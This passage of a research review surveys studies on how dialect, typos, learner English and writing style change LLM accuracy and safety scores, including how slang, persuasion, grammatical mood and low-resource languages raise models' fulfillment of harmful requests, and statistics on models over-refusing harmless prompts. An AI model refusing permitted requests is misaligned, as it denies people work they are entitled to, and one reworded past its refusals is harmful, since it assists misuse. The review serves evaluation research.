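*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 standard Vietnamese items and 2,400 dialect versions of them, written by people from six regions. The tasks were recognizing emotions, judging whether one statement follows from another, and answering two kinds of reading question. The average score across the models was 2.8 points lower on the dialect versions. GPT-4o, the strongest model, lost about 1 point. The other nine were open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

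The average combines very different results from different regions. Scores rose by 0.4 points in the northern dialect, on which standard written Vietnamese is based, and fell by 6.2 points in the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue, in central Vietnam. The largest losses were on questions about a passage, where the question was in dialect but the passage was in standard Vietnamese. A model might know both the dialect word and the standard word for something and still fail to match them.

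Rewrites that changed a question's meaning could explain part of the loss. Two reviewers checked every rewrite and found that 72.1% fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not preserve it. Unless the researchers repaired that 6.5%, the share of questions with a changed meaning is more than twice the average loss, although a model can often still answer correctly when the meaning changes slightly.

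Tran and colleagues also reported "harmful flips", items that a model answered correctly in standard Vietnamese but wrongly in a dialect. The rate was 6.5% for the four central dialects, where scores fell by an average of only 3.9 points. The two figures use slightly different scoring, but the gap between them suggests that models also answered a good many items wrongly in standard Vietnamese but correctly in a dialect.

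### Typing errors

The effect of a typing error depends on what it does to the word. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models with five random sets of errors each, and counted both the answers that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right. Replacing a letter at random lowered scores by 5.9 points on average. The other four errors keep every original letter and lowered scores less: swapping two adjacent letters by 2.8 points, hitting an extra key by 2.1, doubling a letter by 1.4 and dropping a space by 0.9.

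People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so a small typing error can produce nonsense. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) give the example of typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation). They tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 questions. Swapping or replacing letters consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation had little effect.

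Random errors also differ from the errors people make. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing slips on the keyboards of 12 languages. People judged 10 of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random errors. The paper tested 18 open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and they also scored higher with the realistic errors than with random ones. Scores were fairly robust on judging whether one statement follows from another but not on mathematics, where the Qwen models fell from about 40% to 27% when there were seven typos for every ten words.

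MulTypo never alters numbers, which matters because a typo in a number can change the correct answer. If the bakery's "boxes of 12" becomes "boxes of 21", the correct answer changes from 39 to 75, and the grader marks a model wrong for answering the question it received. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, did not protect numbers. On grade-school mathematics, swapped characters turned 77% of right answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% when they did not. Counting only questions first answered correctly overstates the drop, but it should do so by a similar amount in both groups, so the comparison is fair.

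Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with errors in 10% of the words:

| Model | No errors | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

They conclude that reasoning makes a model more fragile. The evidence for this is weak, because with 400 questions an extra loss of about five points could be due to chance. The size of the effect also seems to depend heavily on the setup. In their main experiment, swapped letters cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a later experiment with the same model, benchmark and error rate, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%.

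*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that typos in legal questions lowered every model's accuracy, but unevenly enough that the models' rankings might change.

### English as a second language

Learners' English differs from standard English in vocabulary and grammar, and learners make typing errors too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote benchmark questions as a beginner might, imitating speakers of eight other languages. They then added typos with MulTypo. GPT-5.2 had these scores on MMLU:

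| | No typos | 1 typo per 10 words | 7 typos per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% |
| Beginner, first language French | 73.7% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| Beginner, first language Arabic | 68.8% | 68.4% | 64.1% |

Averaged over the eight languages, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 15.3 points with beginner's English, 4.9 with heavy typos, and 19.7 with both, which is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. The paper reports a much larger interaction, with a combined loss about 11 points smaller than the sum, but these accuracies do not support that.

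A loss of 15 points is surprisingly large for a model that lost only 5 when most of the words contained typos. The rewriting likely damaged some of the questions, because the tool restricts vocabulary to a beginner's level and a question on law or medicine may depend on a technical term that a beginner would not know. Stronger models also had no advantage, although they should have lost less if the only difficulty was understanding learners' English. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 16.4 points and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B lost 12.8. On GSM8K, all four models lost between 19 and 22. A control group of plain rewrites, or a test of whether people could still answer the questions, would help to show whether the rewriting damaged them.

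GPT-5.2's small loss from typos is also hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' results. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene, the models in Liu and colleagues' study lost about 3 points from typos, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning lost 23 in Zhu and colleagues' test. Few HellaSwag questions depend on numbers, so protecting numbers from typos cannot explain much of the difference. The studies may have put typos in different parts of the prompt. For example, only one may have altered the answer options.

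Non-native English seems to do much less harm when only the wording of an instruction changes. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested translation prompts and found that spelling errors did the most harm, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers did little. The errors mainly made models worse at following instructions rather than at translating.

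Less fluent prompts can also get worse responses on open-ended tasks, where there may be no right answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, varying their fluency. The 34 open models did not copy users' misspellings, but they did mirror the prompt's vocabulary and organization, and the least fluent prompts received clearly worse responses overall. People who ask for help because their English is weak may therefore get more poorly written responses than fluent writers do.

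### Email agents

Few of these studies tested recent frontier models. One that did, *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), gave email assistants the same request in different styles. It used 400 questions about the contents of an email archive (EnronQA) and two agent tests, ToolTalk (50 conversations) and WorkBench (90 email tasks), in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with changes in percentage points.

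| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Plain and concise (control) | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |

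A strength of this study is that Chen and colleagues included four kinds of plain rewrite as controls. Of the 12 control results across the three tests, only one was significant, a 9-point loss for concise requests on ToolTalk. That loss is a reason for caution about the other ToolTalk results, since the losses there for Singaporean and Nigerian English are no larger. The losses for indirect and formal requests are larger, and they also appear on WorkBench.

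An indirect request is a hint, such as mentioning a problem without asking for a solution. This may not count as surface style, since a cautious assistant might reasonably wait for a clear instruction before acting. Formality is a better example of pure style, and its effect is surprising because benchmarks usually favor formal prompts. Chen and colleagues found that formal versions often moved the request into a subordinate clause, which may have made the request less obvious.

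The agents mostly failed by doing too little. When requests were formal, GPT-5.6 Terra used no tools in 12.2% of WorkBench tasks, up from 0.4%. This increase was nearly as large as its total drop in accuracy. The model did not take more unwanted actions.

Some of the losses came from the search step, before the model saw any emails. On EnronQA, a search program first picks five emails for the model to read. With a program that matches keywords, adding chatter to the request lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points across three models, because the right email was often missing from the five. With a program that had learned which words matter, GPT-5.6 Terra lost only 3 points. An evaluator who tested the whole assistant with the keyword program would have blamed the model for search errors.

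The dialect versions were generated with Multi-VALUE, with every rule applied wherever possible as a deliberate worst case. Kimi K2.6 still showed no significant loss in any of its eight dialect results. GPT-5.6 Terra showed six significant losses even though it had the highest scores on the original requests, so a more capable model is not necessarily less sensitive to dialect.

### Rare text, tokens or misreading?

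One explanation for these losses is that models handle rare kinds of text badly because they saw little of it in training. Researchers measure rarity with perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises a model. Tran and colleagues measured how perplexity changed in each Vietnamese dialect, using a small Qwen model, and the order nearly matches the order of the losses:

| Region | Perplexity relative to standard Vietnamese | Average change in score |
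|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | +0.4 |
| South | 1.49 | −1.8 |
| South-central coast | 1.90 | −2.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | −2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | −4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | −6.2 |

Six dialects is a small sample, and the rarest versions may also have lost the most meaning. Rarity also doesn't explain why some kinds of change lower scores more than others. Lin and colleagues added typos to standard English until it was as surprising as African American English, and the two larger models they tested still did worse on the dialect. *The Dialect Tax* found the same pattern in small models. Deleting 15% of the letters in ReDial made the text more surprising than the dialect did, but random noise and translation lowered scores by at most 1.23 points, compared with 3.09 for the dialect.

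That comparison also has a weakness, because deleting 15% of letters lowered scores surprisingly little. Deletion at that rate damages more than half of all five-letter words, yet Zhu and colleagues found that single errors in a tenth of the words lowered GSM8K scores by 8 to 28 points. The rebuilt ReDial was multiple-choice, so small models may have guessed correctly often enough to hide part of any loss.

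A second explanation is that a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens (the words and pieces of words into which a model splits its input). Zhu and colleagues found that filler words such as "um", which add tokens without breaking up words, did almost no harm. But errors typical of scanned text, which broke up even more words than typos did, hardly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, perhaps because its training data contained those pieces.

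Tokenization explains the dialect gap less well. In *The Dialect Tax*, Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than standard English, yet these dialects usually lowered scores most in Pan and colleagues' tests. *The Dialect Tax* also tested nine models on ReDial with the text split into single characters, so that neither the dialect nor the standard version had an advantage in how it was split. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. This rules out the splitting of the prompt as the main cause, though the models had still learned English from ordinary tokens.

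The simplest explanation is that models misread the prompt, which fits many of the individual failures, from the misnamed function to the formal request that produced no action. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, typos in the part of a problem needed for the answer lowered scores by 21.0 points, while the same number of typos in an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. If models only misread a dialect, having them first rewrite the question in standard English should help a good deal. When Lin and colleagues tried this, scores generally improved but stayed below what the same models had achieved on the original standard questions, possibly because a model that misreads a question will also mistranslate it.

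## How much do refusal rates and other safety scores depend on style?

A change of style can make a model look safer or less safe, and researchers have measured large changes in both directions. Misreading a question usually lowers a model's score on an exam, but misreading a harmful request may raise its score on a refusal test, because a useless answer counts as a refusal.

### Slang, dialect and misspellings

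In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compiled 440 harmful requests, ten on each of 44 topics, all phrased as commands. They restated each request in 20 ways and gave the versions to eight models. They measured the fulfillment rate, the share of requests to which a model gives substantive help. Help counts as fulfillment even if it follows a warning or an apology, and everything else, including nonsense, counts as refusal.

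The table shows each model's rate on the original commands and the change, in percentage points, for three of the styles.

| Model | Original | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −1 | −2 |
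| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | 0 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +12 | +1 |

Slang raised GPT-4o's rate by 12 points and lowered Mistral 7B's by 11. The average change across the eight models was only about 1 point, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that slang hardly matters. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because subtracting 12 points from every slang score would correct GPT-4o's score but leave Mistral 7B's 23 points too low.

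The small changes in the table are weak evidence that style matters, because each model answered each request only once, with some randomness in its choice of words. If a fifth of the labels changed at random between two versions of the test, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 2 points. Gemma 7B's two falls of 4 points could then be due to chance, but the changes of 11 points or more could not.

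Some style changes shifted fulfillment in a more consistent direction across models. Rephrasing commands as questions lowered fulfillment in six of the eight models, by 13 points in Mistral 7B. One change of register raised it in all eight, but the increase ranged from 8 to 19 points, so a single correction would be several points off for some models. Changing the markup around the prompt raised fulfillment by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma models but had little effect on Llama 3 models.

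A model may fulfill fewer requests because it misunderstands them, rather than because it is more cautious. In one translation, Gemma 7B's fulfillment rate rose by 55 points while Mistral 7B's fell by 58. Mistral 7B's drop was probably due to poor comprehension, since Xie and colleagues note that it struggled with languages that have little training text. Small models from 2024 may also have had some trouble understanding slang, though less than with these languages.

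### The same requests and newer models

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 17 systems. These were nine models, plus four sizes of Qwen3, with each size tested with reasoning on and off. They divided the 20 styles into six ways of writing, five kinds of persuasion, four ciphers and five translations. The table gives fulfillment rates for five of the models.

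| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 17.0% | 18.2% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 33.6% |
| Writing styles, average | 19.3% | 19.9% | 23.6% | 24.1% | 39.0% |
| Persuasion, average | 17.0% | 45.1% | 47.9% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| Ciphers, average | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Translations, average | 9.8% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 18.3% | 41.3% |
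| All 20 styles, average | 13.4% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 32.8% | 44.4% |
| Highest single style | 26.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

GPT-5.5's average over all 20 styles is lower than its rate on the original requests only because of the ciphers and translations. This drop does not necessarily mean that rewording made the model safer because, as Latif and colleagues point out, a model that fails to decode a request gets the same score as one that refuses it. Their scoring probably lowered these rates further. They ran every response to an encoded request through a decoder, so a harmful answer in plain English would have turned into gibberish and counted as no help. They also translated foreign-language responses with a fairly small model and kept only the first 3,000 characters. An evaluator should not average these results with the others.

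Persuasion changes more than the style of a request because it adds reasons to comply. The results matter a great deal for safety, and they show differences between models that otherwise look alike. Persuasion more than doubled the rates of both Claude models but left GPT-5.5's average unchanged. However, these results don't show how a model treats a person who writes casually.

The six writing styles are the closest to surface style, although one uses role play, which changes more than the language. On average, they raised fulfillment by 2.3 points for GPT-5.5, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Changes this small are hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers ran another model, OLMo 3, twice with the same settings, and its rate differed by half a point. The styles had larger effects on the small open models, raising fulfillment by 11.0 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and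 5.4 for Llama 3.2 3B.

That difference changes the ranking. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest fulfillment rate of the five models on the original requests, but came fourth on requests in other writing styles, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who relied on the original requests would have picked it as the safest of the five, and would have been wrong for users who write in other styles.

Other settings can matter more than style. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B raised its fulfillment of the original requests from 37.1% to 58.6%. With reasoning still on, restating the requests in the six writing styles raised the average only to 61.9%.

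The absolute rates also depend on the grader. On the original requests, GPT-5.5 scored 17.0% with the benchmark's own grader and 3.4% with a different one. Graders seem to disagree mostly about harmful requests, since *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a correlation of 0.990 between two graders' scores for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Fulfilling some of the requests is also not clearly a failure, because the benchmark's topics include legal advice, which most of the models in the 2024 study gave, and advice on adult subjects, which OpenAI's rules permit.

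### Why the worst style is not a deployment rate

GPT-5.5's highest rate was 26.1%, for slang, compared with 17.0% for the original requests, a difference of about 40 of the 440 harmful requests. The other five writing styles averaged about 17.9%, so slang accounted for most of the model's sensitivity to writing style.

The highest rate among 20 styles is always somewhat inflated, just as the spread between prompt formats grows as researchers test more of them. If GPT-5.5's true rate had been 17% in every style, chance alone could still have pushed the highest of 20 results to about 20%. The slang result is well above that, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

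Even a real maximum does not show how often a model helps with harmful requests in use. That depends on how people write:

deployment rate = sum over styles of (share of harmful requests in the style × fulfillment rate in the style)

Suppose 5% of harmful requests arrived in slang and the rest resembled the original commands. GPT-5.5's rate would be 0.05 × 26.1% + 0.95 × 17.0% = 17.5%, half a point above the original score. If half of the requests were in slang, it would be 21.6%. An evaluator who does not know these shares can report the rate for each style, but cannot calculate an overall rate for deployment.

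The maximum is more relevant to someone who will keep rewording a request until the model helps. Even the maximum may be too low for that person, because the style that gets the model to help can vary from request to request.

### Requests that change sides

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and four others, including a paraphrase and a translation. The models' average scores changed little. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original form showed significant differences, and most of those were toward safer behavior. The one significant increase in unsafe responses was 5.9 points, for GPT-4o-mini.

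Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help less often in every new form, at rates of 6.5% to 14.3%, compared with 14.9% for the original requests. Yet 48 of the 370 requests (13.0%) got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one new form. In total, 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe response in some form, nearly twice the share for the original form alone. Across the five models, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one in this way.

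If the labels varied at random, counting only the requests that became unsafe would exaggerate the effect, just as counting only the questions a model first answered correctly does. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent two of the models each original request five times, with randomness set to zero. The wording of the responses often varied, but no safe response became unsafe, which rules out chance as the main cause. The test doesn't show which features of the new forms mattered, since a plain paraphrase can also change a borderline decision. Changes in the requests' intent explain little of the result, because leaving out rewrites that seemed to change the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

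Responses to harmless requests were just as unstable. The researchers restated 250 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, in other styles. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other. Changing the style could therefore move borderline decisions toward refusal as well as toward compliance.

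### Refusals of harmless requests

Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how consistently they refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on about 10,700 harmless prompts, which they made by paraphrasing 2,000 originals, sometimes in another register. Mistral 7B refused 499 of the prompts and Qwen3 8B refused 500. By the researchers' measure, 40.9% of Mistral 7B's refusals were seriously inconsistent with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen3 8B's.

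This contrast is difficult to interpret because of how the measure works. For each refused prompt, it finds the five most similar prompts that the model accepted and calculates how differently the model processed them. The calculation uses the model's representations of words and the probabilities it gives them, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to refusal. The measure does not count paraphrases that got different decisions, so an evaluator would find it more useful to know how many of the 2,000 groups contained both refusals and answers.

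Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared wording with other causes of over-refusal. They asked 16 open models to label texts, usually as a person from a particular group would, such as a Black person or a Muslim. The models refused 1.4% of prompts about whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% about politeness and 14.7% about offensiveness. The choice of model had the largest influence on refusals, followed by the task, the group named in the prompt and, last, the prompt's wording.

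The last item in that list still includes some very large effects. The researchers combined three phrasings of the question with three answer formats, which ranged from a free response to a forced choice. The next table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that they cover the same prompts and that each format was equally common.

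| Model | Free response | All three formats | Other two formats, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 52.0% | 17.3% | About 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.7% | 13.2% | About 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | 23.5% | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.3% | 87.4% | 94% |

Qwen1.5 32B showed almost no over-refusal on forced-choice prompts, but it over-refused in half of the cases when free responses were allowed. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models refuse more when they may answer freely, and they include Llama 2 13B among their examples, but their averages imply that Llama 2 13B refused less in that setting. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model, as with slang in SORRY-Bench.

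An instruction to choose one option changes the request slightly, so answer format is not purely a matter of style. This problem is more serious in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), which used several wordings of requests for a recommendation. One wording asked for a list and was never refused. Two others, which asked for advice or whom to trust, were refused 64–84% of the time when they were about doctors or nursing homes. The study calls these wordings paraphrases, but they may be different requests, since a model might reasonably list local doctors and still decline to say which one a patient should trust.

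### Dialect or stated identity?

A model might respond to a dialect itself or to what the dialect suggests about the user. Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave Gemma 3 12B the openings of 2,201 Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. Some versions had the instruction in a dialect, while others had it in standard English after a short biography in which the user stated a race or nationality.

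| Version of the prompt | Responses that did not do the task |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5% |
| African American English, no biography | 5.4% |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 0.8% |
| Standard English, user states that he is White | 20.7% |
| Standard English, user states that he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Standard English, user states that he is Black | 28.9% |

Most of the variation comes from the biography. Haq and Saldías's description of the dialects as a way around the model's safeguards depends on comparing them with prompts that had a biography. Compared with standard English prompts without a biography, Singaporean English led to 82 fewer failures to do the task, which fits their description, but African American English led to 19 more.

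Of these 13,206 responses, 97.8% were what the researchers call soft refusals, mostly requests for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. Asking for the rest of a prompt is a sensible reply to half a sentence, so the rates are weak evidence about the model's safeguards. The comparison between users is still informative, because every user sent the same half-sentences. The model gave no answer 8.2 percentage points more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, a difference of one word in the prompt.

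The evidence about dialect is weaker than the number of responses suggests. The researchers wrote one instruction in each dialect, with help from a language model, and placed it before all 2,201 openings. This gives a precise rate for that instruction but not for the dialect, since a different sentence in Singaporean English might have produced a rate closer to 4.5%. The study also lacks a biography that leaves out race and nationality, so it does not separate the effect of mentioning identity from the effect of adding any personal details in the rise from 4.5% to about 20%. The other model in the study, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused.

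*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) varied the wording of users' statements about themselves. Small models refused more requests when the prompt mentioned a legal role, such as lawyer, and they still did so after the researchers reworded the statement. The size of the effect was less stable. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording of the lawyer's statement and 12 with the other, while the model Apertus refused 34 with the original wording and 57 with the new one, a rise of 11.5 percentage points.

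### Tests of social bias

Some safety scores do not involve refusals. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence expresses a stereotype about a group, and the other is nearly identical but usually names a different group. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

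Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, restyled the sentences and retested eight models, all now old, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Informal rewriting lowered every model's average score by 4.1 to 8.3 points, and formal rewriting lowered every score by 1.7 to 7.8 points. Llama 2 13B fell from 67.2% to 58.9% after informal rewriting, which would look like the removal of almost half its bias. Adding a neutral opening phrase or an exclamation mark changed the averages by less than 2 points.

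Formal and informal rewriting both lowered the scores, so register cannot be the whole explanation. The rewriting may also have interfered with the test. The two sentences in each original pair differ in little besides the group they mention. If the rewriting program phrased them differently, the model's preference could depend on the phrasing instead, which would push the score toward 50% without any change in bias. This is unlikely to be the only cause, because the model's choices would have to become random on about half of the pairs to account for Llama 2 13B's fall. Making exactly the same changes to both sentences in each pair would settle the question.

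Scores for particular kinds of bias moved further. Informal rewriting lowered OPT-2.7B's score for stereotypes about appearance from 74.6% to 50.7%, so a clear bias seemed to vanish. But that category has only 63 pairs, so the fall reflects a net change in about 15 of them.

A change of style can also affect a model's score on one bias test but barely affect it on another. One neutral opening phrase changed OPT-13B's average on CrowS-Pairs by half a point. WinoBias tests whether a model is better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the sentence fits a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. On one of its two sentence types, the same phrase widened OPT-13B's accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that don't from 11.2 to 24.3 points, while Mistral 7B's gap grew only from 11.3 to 12.0. OPT-13B therefore appears about twice as biased as Mistral 7B with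 the phrase, though the two appear about equally biased without it.

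## Why do refusals change when only the style does?

When a model refuses fewer harmful requests in casual English than in formal English, it may be worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in casual English, or less likely to refuse requests of any kind. If it instead helps with fewer harmful requests, it may only have misinterpreted them. These causes need different fixes, and the refusal rate on harmful requests isn't enough to distinguish them.

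### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone sounded, separates the ability to recognize harm from the willingness to refuse. It treats the model as if it gave every request a harm score and refused whenever the score passed a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so the model lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. If *H* is the refusal rate on harmful requests and *F* is the rate on harmless ones, then

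*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The discriminability, *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. With a lower *c*, the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

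Here is an invented model in standard English and in two other styles:

| | Harmful requests refused (*H*) | Harmless requests refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Style A | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Style B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

For style A, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.05) = −1.645, so *d′* is 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 and *c* is −½(0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40. The model separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before, but it is less cautious. In style B, it is as cautious as before but much worse at separating the two kinds of request. A test with only harmful requests would give an 80% refusal rate for both styles.

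A developer could restore the 90% refusal rate for harmful requests by lowering the threshold. This would raise over-refusal to about 11% in style A, close to the rate in standard English, but to 34% in style B.

An evaluator can also write the signal detection model as a regression, z(*P*) = −*c* + *d′X*, where *P* is the chance of refusal and *X* is ½ for a harmful request and −½ for a harmless one. A style that changes *c* moves both refusal rates in the same direction. A style that changes *d′* changes the slope, much as non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF) does for an exam item.

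Both estimates are fairly noisy. With 100 requests of each kind, the 95% margin of error for standard English in the table would be about 0.5 for *d′* and 0.2 for *c*.

### System prompts mostly change caution

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this analysis to system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). They kept the users' requests fixed and tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, such as those telling the model to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests or to ask about unclear ones. Each kind had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. The table shows the averages for each level.

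| Instruction | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

More detailed instructions made the models refuse more but did not reliably make them better at choosing what to refuse. The kind of instruction had a similar effect. The criterion was 0.55 with instructions to answer and 0.30 with instructions to refuse, and every model moved in that direction. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

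Discriminability also varied somewhat with the kind of instruction, from 2.25 for instructions to rely on evidence to 2.46 for instructions to answer. This range can't be compared directly with the criterion's, because a change of 0.21 in *d′* moves z(*H*) and z(*F*) by only about 0.1 each, while a change of 0.25 in *c* moves each by 0.25.

Discriminability (*d′*) varied much more with the choice of model than with any instruction, from 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others answered 850. The formula for *d′* gives infinity when a refusal rate is 0% or 100%, so Gupta and Tanwisuth added 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this correction, a perfect record gives a *d′* of 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, but 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250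 harmless ones. A comparison of two models that make almost no mistakes can therefore depend on how many responses the evaluator collected.

The labels are another weakness. About a third of all responses asked for clarification, and the researchers counted these as non-refusals even when the request was harmful. The main grader was a small Llama model that was given only the response, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses from the proprietary models. The main result still held when the researchers limited the analysis to the ten open models or to 28 requests that all 13 models had answered.

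An instruction to refuse more often changes what the developer asks for, so the study is not evidence about surface style. It did include different wordings of each instruction but pooled them in the analysis.

### Grammar and language

Some studies of form include both harmful and harmless requests, which makes it possible to calculate *d′* and *c* from their results. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones in seven other grammatical forms. They sent each harmful request ten times to each of 16 models and measured the share of requests that got harmful help at least once. The worst form raised that share by 15 to 71 percentage points over the original form, depending on the model.

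For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they also counted refusals of the harmless requests. Here are two of the eight forms:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form with the most over-refusal | 98% | 30% | 2.48 | −0.72 |
| Form with the fewest refusals of harmful requests | 76% | 8% | 2.08 | 0.34 |

The change in grammar mostly made the model less cautious. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests both fell by 22 points. The change in *c* is far too large to be chance, while the change in *d′* is within the margin of error for 100 requests of each kind. Someone who tested only the harmful requests would instead conclude that the model had become worse at spotting harm.

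Changing the language can affect discrimination much more. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of text online and 43.9% in six languages with little. In two of those six, Sinhala and Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B refused almost the same share of harmful requests (67.0% and 66.6%). But it refused 5.8% of harmless requests in Sinhala and 30.4% in Yoruba, so *d′* was 2.01 in Sinhala and 0.94 in Yoruba. A more cautious threshold might be acceptable in Sinhala, but in Yoruba it would block a large share of harmless requests.

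### Confusion that looks like safety

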